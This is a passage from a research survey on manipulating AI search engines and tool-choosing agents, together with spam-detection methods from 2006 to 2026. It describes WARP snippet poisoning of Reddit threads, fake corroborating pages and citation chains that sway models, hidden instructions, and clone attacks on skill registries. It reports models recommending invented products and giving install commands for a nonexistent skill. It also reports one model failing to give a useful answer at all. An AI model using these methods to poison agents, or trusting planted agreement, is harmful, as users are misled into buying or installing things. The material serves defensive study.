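| Segmented text | Halves the length of paragraphs |
| Relevance enhancement | Cuts side matter and describes the product at more length |
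| Q&A formatting | Puts a question before each paragraph |

Another 50 sites had no optimisation, and 50 used semantic confusion. Segmented text and query stuffing did best overall. Of the test sites that Perplexity retrieved, 28% used segmented text, 20% used query stuffing, and 7% were unoptimised.

Those percentages are shares of the successful attacks, not success rates. With nine kinds of site that did equally well, each would score 11.1% whether every site got through or only one in a thousand did. The claim that the two best attacks "double the manipulation rate" is therefore relative to plain pages, and we can't tell from it how often any of them work. Some of the shares are also based on very little data. At the last stage, all of Perplexity's are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that only eight sites got that far. The queries also told each system to search only the researchers'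 domain, as in the 2024 tests, so the sites never had to outrank anyone else's.

### Thirteen words on a page that agents already read

Anyone can comment on a Reddit thread that search engines already return, so a spammer doesn't have to get a new page ranked. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) built an attack called WARP on this idea. They tested it against deep-research agents, which run many searches on a single question and write a report with citations. The three open systems they chose (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the 176 test questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food near Austin.

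User-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can add to a site, made up 17% to 23% of the pages these agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. An attacker also needs to know whether the same page keeps coming back. Zhang and colleagues call the measure of this recurrence. For a page $u$ it is

$$\text{recurrence}(u)=\frac{n_u}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of related questions on a topic, and $n_u$ is the number of those questions for which the agent retrieves the page. A thread that an agent retrieves for 12 of 16 questions about cancelling Comcast would score 0.75. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. Rewording a query removed nearly all the spam in SEO-Bench, but it gives little protection against a page with high recurrence, which turns up under many wordings.

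Zhang and colleagues put software between the agent and the search engine because they considered it unethical to post anything on the live web. Only when the engine returned the target page did the software add about 13 words to the page's snippet, the summary of around 25 words that appears under a search result. In one case it added a sentence praising Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

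An attack of this kind can fail at several points, so the researchers recorded separately whether the agent received the altered page, whether the report cited it, and whether the report named the attacker's product. With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
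| Report named the product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the product, counting only runs that received the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The figures of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract come from the last row, so they are the rates at which reports named the product, counting only runs in which the page appeared. The abstract wrongly describes them as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text. Over all runs, the attack got its product named 22% to 37% of the time. Altering three pages per topic raised that to between 33% and 46%.

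The effect depended on the topic. When the agents received the altered page, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents never received the altered page, because almost no public page recurred across those questions. A later test used 460 more varied questions about supplements and similar substances, adapted from Reddit posts. Co-STORM received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%.

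The thirteen words make up about a third of the text the agent sees from that page. A real comment at the bottom of a long thread might never reach the snippet, so the researchers also ran a harder version in which the agent read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. With three altered threads per topic, the agents named the product in 18% to 31% of reports, so the attack doesn't depend on the snippet. The comment must survive until a search engine indexes it, though, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test how quickly moderators would delete it. The researchers also picked their targets from records of what the agents had retrieved for the same questions. An attacker could collect such records from an open system, but commercial systems reveal only the sources they cite.

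Commercial products seem to differ widely in how exposed they are. Across the same 176 questions, user-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

The obvious defence is to ignore such content altogether. When the researchers blocked eight large platforms, Co-STORM's average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They call this a loss of quality, but 0.04 points is tiny. However, a small language model produced the scores, which may well not reflect what a reader would lose. For example, somebody trying to cancel Comcast probably wants to hear from people who have managed it. The block also doesn't cover the many smaller forums where strangers can post. Filters that look for planted text in each page did poorly in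 the same study.

### Fake agreement and hidden commands

Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks on a single, fairly old model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues compared 13 newer models in June 2026 using SearchGEO, a test with 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers took real Google results and replaced the top one or top three with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's answer recommended that product or service.

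Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, and the average over all 13 models was 13.4%. The kind of attack made as much difference as the model:

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Promotional snippet on a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
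| One page posing as an official or expert source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions were the main method of attack in the 2024 tests on Bing, where direct attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. By 2026, hidden instructions had almost stopped working, at least in the form tested here. Chen, Ren and colleagues think this is because safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse commands in the text they read. A page that only offers false evidence contains no command for the model to refuse.

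Agreement between sources was especially persuasive. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. Repeating the same source didn't help. Giving more weight to three sources than to one is reasonable when they are independent, but the model treated the planted pages as if they were. Link farms exploited the same assumption of independence in search engines that counted links, and three web pages cost much less than a link farm.

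In 15% of the cases where the chain of citations failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. A defensive prompt that told the model to scrutinise its sources cut the attack's overall success rate on Gemini 3 Flash only from 31.4% to 24.6%.

The two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it already knew. Relying on prior knowledge works for familiar products, but a model knows much less about new software.

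In a small extra test, the researchers asked both models to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and planted three pages that agreed on a skill that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill and gave the exact install command in all ten cases, while Claude refused in all ten. But even with no planted pages, Claude failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a genuine way to add skills to it existed. In a wider test across three skill ecosystems, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted an invented skill in 16 of 18 cases. The samples are small, but these tests come closer than anything else in this literature to an agent choosing its own tools, and a model's near-perfect score on consumer products did not predict how it would do on skills.

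### Does honest rewriting help?

Most website owners want AI systems to cite their pages more often, but don't plant fake authorities to achieve this. An industry now sells them advice under the name generative engine optimisation (GEO). The usual advice is to write more authoritatively, add statistics or quotations, or simplify the language.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested whether such edits work, using more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents that ranged from shop listings and video games to news and debates. For each query, they rewrote a document, gave it to a model along with its competitors, and checked whether the model cited it earlier in the answer than before. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every method made the average result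 on shop listings worse.

The best rewriting method was to put a short summary at the top of the page. On shop listings, this moved a product up by an average of 0.36 places with GPT-4o-mini. Moving the unedited listing to the front of the documents the model reads raised the product by 2.77 places. Ranking high through ordinary search engine optimisation therefore still matters more than rewriting the page.

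The paper that introduced the term GEO reported much better results in 2024. According to Puerto and colleagues, it mainly counted how many words of the answer dealt with a source, and a source can get more words without being cited any earlier. The two models they tested are now old, but *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of commercial AI search services, also found that rewriting a page moves it very little, and that a well-known brand name has more effect.

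Any small advantage shrinks as others copy the method. Puerto and colleagues let between one and ten competitors use the same method, and the average gain for each one using it fell towards zero as more of them did so. This has to happen in a ranking, because one page can move up only if another moves down. If all sellers rewrite their pages honestly, they end up roughly where they started, despite the work of rewriting.

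Position mattered in the test by Puerto and colleagues but made no significant difference in SearchGEO, which placed the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results. The two tests measured different things. Puerto and colleagues looked at the order in which a model cites documents that are all relevant, and a small advantage can decide that order. SearchGEO tested whether a model would recommend something at all, which probably depends more on the amount of apparent evidence. In tool selection, too, order mattered most when the tools were equally good.

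### A hot-dog contest that never took place

Nearly all these experiments controlled what the model could find. In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain ran a test on the live web. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had used a personal website with little traffic to post an article about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put him first. Within 24 hours, he said, Google's AI and ChatGPT were both repeating the claim as fact.

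This was an easy case because nobody else had written about the subject, so the page was almost certain to be among the results and no other source contradicted it. When a reporter at Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, the AI still named Germain as champion. Germain attributed this to the additional support his claim had by then, including a BBC article that repeated it while pointing out that it was false. If so, the system was counting sources without accounting for what they reported.

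A more systematic live test had mixed results. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Google's spam policies have covered attempts to manipulate AI answers since at least June 2026, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026).

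### Why the figures run from 0.2% to 77%

To sway an answer, a page has to reach the model and then persuade it. The experiments differ far more on the first step than on the second:

| Study | How the page reached the model | How often it did | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hong and colleagues | Old spam had to turn up for a new search | about 2% of searches | 15% of these pages appeared in the references |
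| Zhang and colleagues | Text added to a page that agents often retrieve | 57–76% of runs | 38–51% of reports named the product |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues | Researchers put it at the top of the results | always | 0–31% of answers recommended the product |
| Nestaas and colleagues | The prompt sent the engine to the right domain | by design | Bing recommended the invented camera 59% of the time |

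The last column mixes citations with recommendations, so only large differences mean much. Even so, SEO-Bench's result there is much less reassuring than its headline result. Perplexity and Komo cited about a third of the spam pages they retrieved. A newer model doesn't necessarily do better. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), GPT-5.5 with no defence had ten documents, one of them manipulated, and used the manipulated one as a source in 45% of answers, although it might have used an honest document in its place just as often.

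Commercial data show a split similar to the one in the experiments. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) covers 34,960 answers to questions that named no brand. When GPT hadn't searched for a brand by name, it mentioned the brand in 49.0% of answers that cited the brand's own website and 2.8% of answers that didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 58.4% and 3.8%. These are only correlations, since a brand that suits the question is more likely both to be cited and to be mentioned.

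No single success rate will hold for long. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, lists several things that change the outcome, including the engine, the date, the user's location, the wording of the query and whether the system searches at all.

Getting a page in front of the model is difficult for a lone spammer, but companies can pay for it. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one paid promotion network across three Chinese platforms for user-generated content and linked it to 1,985 accounts and about 466,000 promotional placements. Across nine AI search engines from the US and China, the network accounted for 4.5% to 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. An attacker in an open tool catalogue may need far less, since ten well-placed fake listings were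 often enough in the ToolFlood experiments.

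## Can manipulated text be caught by reading it?

Software can catch a good deal of manipulated text by reading it, but mostly the crude kind. A classifier can measure signs of keyword stuffing, gibberish and hard selling, but it finds no such signs in calm, fluent text that is false. Filters also look better in experiments than they would in a registry, where most listings are probably honest and even a low false-alarm rate would wrongly accuse many developers.

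### Counting words and compressing pages

The early work on web pages relied on simple measurements. For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl by Microsoft's MSN Search. They marked 2,364 (13.8%) as spam, then looked for features that set those pages apart.

| Feature | Why spam might differ | What the sample showed |
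|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | Keyword stuffing adds words | Longer pages were more often spam, but almost no length band was mostly spam |
| Words in the title | Some engines gave titles extra weight | Most pages with 24 or more title words were spam, but only 1.2% of pages had such titles |
| Average word length | Spammers ran words together ("freemp3") to match mistyped queries | Half the pages averaging 8 letters a word were spam |
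| Compression ratio | Repeated text compresses well | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Likelihood of phrases | Random word lists contain improbable phrases | Spam was more common among pages with very rare phrases and pages with very common ones |

A page's compression ratio is its normal size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip stores a repeated passage once and then refers back to it, so a page that contains the same paragraph ten times has a far higher ratio than an ordinary page, which has a ratio of about 2.

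For phrases, the researchers cut each page into overlapping runs of $n$ words, usually three or four, and looked up how common each run was in the whole crawl:

$$\text{IndepLH} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(w_{i+1}\cdots w_{i+n})$$

Here $k$ is the number of runs on the page and $P$ is the share of all runs in the crawl that match the given run. A high score means the page is made of unusual phrases.

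No single feature worked well. A classifier using only the compression ratio, the best of them, found 27.9% of the spam, and the published counts imply that over a third of the pages it flagged were legitimate. Ntoulas and colleagues then used all the features in a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that software learns from labelled examples. They built ten trees in sequence, training each with more weight on the pages that earlier trees got wrong, and combined the trees' predictions by vote. The combined classifier found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.3% of legitimate pages. Of the pages it flagged, 91.1% were spam.

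MSN's crawler had already discarded some spam, so what remained was probably harder to detect than average. But spammers had not yet had a chance to respond to the classifier. The researchers pointed out that a spammer could fool one measure, the share of very common words on a page, by repeating one common word.

### What "99% spam-free" measures

Google's current system, SpamBrain, learns patterns from data. It launched in 2018, and Google (2022) reported that it identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020. Google (2023) reported a further fivefold rise in 2022. The combined increase, roughly thirtyfold in two years, could mean that SpamBrain improved, that spam increased, or both. Neither report gives the share of spam that SpamBrain misses or the share of honest sites it flags.

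Google's best-known figure is that "more than 99% of visits from Search are spam-free". A visit is a click, so a spam page that a searcher sees but skips isn't counted. The previous year's report used searches instead of visits, and Google didn't explain how it counted either one. If Google relied on its own systems to identify spam, any spam pages they missed would count as spam-free.

The average can also hide a high spam rate in the searches that spammers target. Suppose 5% of visits come from such searches, like those for loans or pills, and 15% of those visits end on a spam page. Then only 0.75% of all visits reach spam, and the 99% claim is true. An agent choosing a tool is closer to the loan search than to the average search.

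Google has had to work harder against spam since language models made text easy to produce. In October 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* that Google said it had released so many spam updates that year because there was so much more new content. Later that month, Google's John Mueller advised site owners against low-effort tactics for ranking in AI search, such as listicles, because the systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Spammers who need only a few weeks to make a profit may still succeed before that happens.

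### Spam that never repeats itself

AI-written text is easy to detect only when nobody tries to hide its origin, and detecting it isn't the same as detecting spam. On company blog posts, *SlopShape* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of unedited AI writing, but finds word-level detection unreliable once the text has been reworded. Google's policy on mass-produced pages covers those made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software produced them.

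Google's published 2026 research on video platforms relies even less on content. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) say that content-based moderation fails against spammers who use AI to produce endless variations that no duplicate detector will match. Their system looks for groups of related accounts before it classifies the material. On 16,250 candidate channels, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of the innocent ones, or at most about eight channels. Another version of the abstract, by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), reports that six months of use led to the removal of 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups, an average of under three channels per group. Neither version gives the share of spam channels that the system missed.

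A companion system, described by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues in *The Synthetic Gap*, uses AI agents as investigators. One agent examines content, one examines behaviour, one maps links between channels, and a fourth weighs their findings. Identical operating systems and uploads within the same five seconds would count as evidence of coordination, even if the videos were very different. The researchers plan to measure accuracy but report no figure for it. *Google uses AI to hunt video spam* (Vennick, 2026) notes that Google hasn't confirmed using the system in Search.

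### Perplexity filters

For text aimed at language models, the oldest filter is a descendant of the phrase test from 2006. A language model gives a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a measure of how surprising a text of $n$ tokens is:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects texts above some threshold. Ntoulas and colleagues' second phrase measure, based on how likely each word was given the two before it, is the logarithm of perplexity for a much simpler model.

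A perplexity filter is suited to catching attacks that use gradients. An attacker with a copy of the ranking model's weights can calculate which token changes would raise a listing's rank and use them to build a string to append to the listing. The string usually reads as gibberish and has high perplexity.

Perplexity filters rarely catch fluent persuasive text. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a perplexity filter on 1,152 persuasive texts and caught 3% to 5% of them. In *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the successful fluent edits had lower perplexity than the original product descriptions. A strict enough filter would therefore reject the original descriptions before the manipulated ones.

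Even gibberish can escape a filter with a badly set threshold. Yu and colleagues' filter scored text in windows of ten tokens and kept the worst score, so that a long ordinary description couldn't dilute the score of a short strange string. With a threshold carried over from other data, it caught only 22% of 1,776 strings from StealthRank, an attack that optimises for fluency as well as rank.

### SCI-Defense: is this text arguing?

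SCI-Defense, the system Yu and colleagues built, starts from the sensible observation that successful attacks tend to argue for a product rather than describe it. In one of their examples, a listing for a car hose rose from tenth place to first after the attack added an invented customer's story to the end. The customer described failed purchases, disparaged two rival products by name and concluded that this hose was the best. The story contains no gibberish or instructions to the model, but it is clearly an argument.

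The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads each listing and scores it from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads to a verdict.
2. Software combines the five scores into one, in which the strongest device usually decides.
3. Two cheap checks look for high perplexity and for inflated relevance, such as a listing crammed with the words of the query.
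4. If any check crosses its threshold, the listing drops to the bottom of the ranking. The system records the reason so that the seller can appeal.

The combined score is the larger of two numbers. One is a weighted average of the five scores. The other is a boost that depends only on the highest score, $m$, and applies once $m$ reaches 0.65:

$$\text{boost}=0.6\,m+0.11$$

The rejection threshold is 0.55. A listing that scores 0.8 on one device gets at least 0.59 overall and is rejected, while one that scores 0.5 on all five devices gets 0.5 overall and passes.

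Yu and colleagues tested this on Amazon listings and web passages. The attacking model rewrote its text until the target ranked first or five rounds had passed. SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a target into the top three.

Detection was much weaker on web pages, at only 50% for one kind of attack and 77% for the other. People argue more subtly for articles than for products. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged the texts, so the attacks may have been easier to detect because they were in its own style. A larger model from the same company gave similar verdicts on a subset of the texts, but this only partly addresses the problem.

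Some text can change the ranking without containing an argument. A listing that claimed to suit every user and vehicle rose in the ranking in 17.5% of queries, and the system caught only 0.8% of such listings. It also caught only 2% to 3% of rewrites that merely sounded confident or added made-up statistics, but those rewrites rarely reached the top three.

A platform could instead have a model paraphrase every listing in neutral language before ranking. On a smaller set of attacks, paraphrasing stopped 98 of the 105 that would otherwise have succeeded, while SCI-Defense stopped 104. Paraphrasing also pushed more honest items out of the top three (4.0%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense). But it worked better against the confident rewrites, invented sources and similar edits, stopping 35 of 51 otherwise successful attacks, compared with 10 for SCI-Defense. Paraphrasing doesn't depend on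 recognising the manipulation, so it can weaken tricks that nobody has catalogued yet.

### GEO Defender: learning from pairs

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that rewrite a web page to suit an AI search engine's preferences while keeping its facts the same. This kind of text is harder to catch because checking facts can't expose it. The paper's defence, GEO Defender, works at two points.

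The first is the reranker, a small model that ranks retrieved documents and passes the top five to the main model. The researchers left the original reranker unchanged and trained a small add-on with pairs of documents. The pairs teach it to rank a manipulated page below both its original version and a different honest page. The second comparison is there so that the add-on doesn't just memorise what one method does to one page. A further penalty stops it from favouring one honest page over the other.

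The second is a set of written notes for the main model. The system answers practice queries, and an analysing model compares the answers that avoided the manipulated page with those that used it or threw out good evidence. It writes down how the two groups differed, along with warnings about when a suspicious feature is harmless. These notes go into the prompt for each new query.

The researchers built the defence from 36 examples of three rewriting methods and tested it on 616 examples of seven methods. The defence reduced the share of answers that used the manipulated page from 50.32% to 6.20%, averaged over five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A perplexity filter left the share at 50.03%, and a general warning in the prompt left it at 46.98%. With the defence, answers used 94% as much honest evidence as they did when there was no manipulated page.

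The 6.20% figure suggests that the defence penalises rewritten pages rather than only removing the advantage they gained. Each query had ten candidate documents, so if every answer used at least one, the average document would be used at least 10% of the time. The rewritten pages seem to fall below that level even though they were still relevant and accurate. The penalty may deter manipulation, but it could also affect a site owner who added genuine statistics on an adviser's recommendation. The test had no separate group of honestly optimised pages, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

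### Fifteen methods on one scale

Different studies use different attacks, models and scoring, so their success rates are hard to compare. Nimase and colleagues tested 15 methods on the same 729 target items and four ranking models. The table shows gains on the main ranking model, Llama 3.1-8B, converted into places in a list of ten. The judge, a language model that checks for content meant to influence a ranking, is set to flag 6% of honest descriptions. The last column adds a filter for promotional words, and together the judge and this filter flag 10% of honest descriptions.

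| Method | Places gained | Flagged by judge | Places gained after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient strings (three methods) | 0.1–0.3 | 55–100% | 0 |
| One-shot persuasive addition | 0.5 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Repeated search, Llama attacker | 1.6 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Repeated search, Qwen attacker | 1.6 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 1.1 | 31% | 0.1 |
| Added quotations | 0.9 | 76% | 0.1 |
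| Added citations | 0.9 | 63% | 0.2 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 74% | 0.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.7 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Summary written for a model | 0.7 | 18% | 0.4 |

The table leaves out the four weakest rewriting styles. In the repeated search, an attacking model proposes additions, tries them on the ranker and builds on the best ones. This search beat the gradient methods even though they had access to the ranker's weights, probably because only the search used feedback from the actual ranking prompt. Hiding the model therefore gives a registry little protection if developers can watch how their listings rank.

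Nimase and colleagues found that the judge gave clearly higher scores to manipulated text for every manipulation method that worked. But a filter has to use a threshold, and at the chosen one the judge missed 90% of the authoritative rewrites. Most of the rewrites it did flag hadn't gained anything. The promotional-word filter caught different texts, so the two did better together.

Detection also depends on what the judge is asked. This judge flagged 74% of the edits that added statistics, while SCI-Defense caught under 3% of similar edits. SCI-Defense's judge scored specific persuasion devices and used a stricter threshold. An authoritative tone was hard for both judges to detect.

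Thresholds also don't transfer well between datasets. One that flagged 5% of honest descriptions in four of the datasets flagged 43% in the fifth. Descriptions of weather tools and database tools are written quite differently, so a registry would probably need a separate threshold for each category.

### A filter that rejected the honest skills

In *Agent Skill Security*, published in July, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) report the test that comes closest to an agent's own choice of skills. They took 177 real skills from a public marketplace, many with overlapping functions, and wrote 440 requests. An embedding search returned five skills for each request, and an attack counted as successful if at least one of the five was malicious.

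Old-fashioned keyword stuffing got skills into the top five for only 12.27% of requests, below the 31.82% the researchers report for ordinary skills. Generic terms leave a skill without a close match to any particular request in the embedding space. Stuffing succeeded 37.73% of the time when a language model optimised the text. Publishing several optimised clones of one skill succeeded 91.82% of the time, and the clones took an average of 2.84 of the top five places.

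The defence, a validation layer with fixed rules, rejected skills that nearly duplicated another skill's instructions, had sensitive terms in their instructions that their description didn't mention, or asked for permissions their description didn't justify. Clones fell from 2.84 places to 0.27, a cut of 90.6%, and keyword stuffing fell to zero.

But the same rules rejected 158 of the 177 honest skills, or 89%, because they treated terms like "http" and "post" as suspicious, and many honest skills use those terms. With clones filling over half the list, the search still found the right honest skill for 40.91% of requests before filtering, but for only 6.14% after. The filter removed honest skills at nearly the same rate as clones, so the 90.6% cut is poor evidence that it could tell them apart.

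Badhe and colleagues conclude that such crude matching is unsuitable during search, and recommend more careful checks when a developer publishes a skill. Rewriting worked better in their study, too. A language model stripped badges, endorsements and promotional phrases from descriptions before the agent chose. When the list included a malicious skill with fake recommendations, this reduced how often the agent picked it from 45.64% to 8.72%.

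### When manipulation is rare

Even a filter that tells honest and manipulated text apart well can be wrong about most of what it flags. Take a registry with 10,000 listings, of which 1% are manipulative, and a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 95 of the 100 manipulative listings. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged listing is manipulative is

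$$\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.02\times 0.99}\approx 0.32$$

so about two in three accusations are false. On a collection the size of the 1.3 million MCP tools in the first section, the same filter would flag some 26,000 honest tools.

The 2006 filter looked good partly because spam was common in its sample. If spam had made up 1% of pages instead of 13.8%, with the same error rates, only 39% of the pages it flagged would have been spam, not 91%. The 1% is an assumption, because nobody knows the true share of manipulative listings in tool registries. The experiments, however, usually test about as many attacks as honest texts, or a list with one attack in ten.

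When a false alarm removes one of 20 similar tools, users hardly notice, but its developer may lose all its traffic. That is a reason to have a flag trigger a second check rather than removal. In the example, a second filter with the same error rates would leave 90 manipulative listings and 4 honest ones flagged, provided its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Two language models reading the same description will probably make many of the same mistakes, but checking the publisher's other accounts is more likely to produce different ones.

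### False text that reads like honest text

The basic objection to all these filters is that a listing's words don't determine whether it is true. "Returns hourly forecasts for Tokyo" can be true of one weather tool and false of another, and no classifier can separate two identical sentences. Li and colleagues make a related point about their rewritten pages: the statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing that attackers add are also marks of good, honest writing.

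Filtering may be useful even if it doesn't catch everything, because it can make manipulation harder or less effective. SCI-Defense gives some support for this. A simple length check caught over 80% of its attacks, because their arguments were several times as long as an honest listing. Shortening the attacks to get past that check meant cutting most of the argument, and the share that reached the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%.

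The extra effort isn't always large, though. In GEO-BENCH, authoritative rewrites kept over 90% of their gain after the judge screened them, and a language model can produce one in a single call. The attackers in these studies also couldn't practise against the filter, whereas a real developer could submit new versions of a listing until one got through.

Filtering for tone could also push manipulators towards worse behaviour, such as inventing facts. If a registry penalises "the best weather tool available", a dishonest developer can write "updates every five minutes" instead. In the tests with GPT-5.4, one checkable fact won about as many requests as one superlative, and the model cannot verify the fact from the listing. The 5 MB file tool could claim a 2 GB limit without consequence until somebody sent it a large file.

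## Did link analysis hold up, and could tools have an equivalent?

Link analysis held up against spammers only after search companies stopped treating all links alike. PageRank, the original method, gave every page a little influence, so anyone who could make enough pages could make one of them look important. Methods that trace links from a few vetted sites are much harder to manipulate, although they can't score pages that those links don't reach. Tools have no equivalent yet. The best candidate is probably the record of which services agents pay for, which has had one substantial test.

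### How PageRank works

A text filter has only the owner's words to go on, but a link to a page usually comes from somebody else. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, built on this in PageRank, which they published in 1998. The score of page $i$ is

$$p_i = c\sum_{j \to i}\frac{p_j}{\text{out}(j)}+\frac{1-c}{N}$$

The sum runs over every page $j$ that links to page $i$. $p_j$ is that page's score, $\text{out}(j)$ is the number of links on it, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor $c$ is usually 0.85.

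One way to picture this is a reader who clicks on links at random, but 15% of the time jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends on it. A link from a high-scoring page therefore counts for more, and a page with many links passes less of its score through each one. The last term comes from the random jumps and guarantees every page a minimum score, even if nobody links to it.

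### A thousand pages that link to one

Suppose a spammer makes $k$ pages that link only to one target page, and the target links back to all of them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved in *Link Spam Alliances* that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

Write $p$ for the target's score, $b$ for the score of each farm page, and $L$ for any score that flows to the target from outside the farm. Each farm page gets an equal share of what the target passes on, plus the minimum:

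$$b=\frac{c\,p}{k}+\frac{1-c}{N}$$

The target gets the outside score, what the $k$ farm pages pass on, and the minimum:

$$p=L+c\,k\,b+\frac{1-c}{N}$$

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{L}{1-c^2}+\frac{ck+1}{(1+c)N}$$

With $c=0.85$, $k=1{,}000$ and no outside links, the target scores about $460/N$. The average page scores $1/N$ (if every page has at least one link), and a page that nobody links to scores $0.15/N$. The farm's whole score comes from the minimum that PageRank gives to each page, so a spammer can get a high score by paying only for hosting.

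Outside links raise the target's score far more than farm pages do, though. Suppose the spammer gets a link onto a respected site, perhaps by posting on an unmoderated message board, and the link passes on a score of $100/N$. The target gains $360/N$, because the farm sends back much of the score that the target passes to it. The spammer would need about 780 more farm pages to get the same gain.

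Spammers can also gain by cooperating. If two spammers with 1,000 farm pages each link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the farm pages, both targets rise from $460/N$ to $851/N$. The two farms have the same total score as before, but less of it sits on the farm pages, which the spammers don't need anyone to find.

### TrustRank: start from sites that people have checked

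Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed only the last term of PageRank. When the imaginary reader gives up on clicking links, the next page is always one of a small set of seeds that a person has vetted:

$$t_i = c\sum_{j \to i}\frac{t_j}{\text{out}(j)}+(1-c)\,d_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the trust score of page $i$. If there are $s$ seeds, $d_i$ is $1/s$ for a seed and zero for every other page. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

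The researchers tried this on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They ran PageRank with all the links reversed to find seeds from which many other sites could be reached. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories onto their own sites. The researchers discarded sites that no major directory listed, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand, and kept 178. Each had an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university, company or government body.

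They then checked the sample behind the first section's 18% spam estimate, which covered 20 bands of sites ordered by PageRank. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank band were spam, as were 50% in the ninth and tenth bands. When they ranked sites by TrustRank instead, the top five bands contained almost no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank band fell an average of seven bands.

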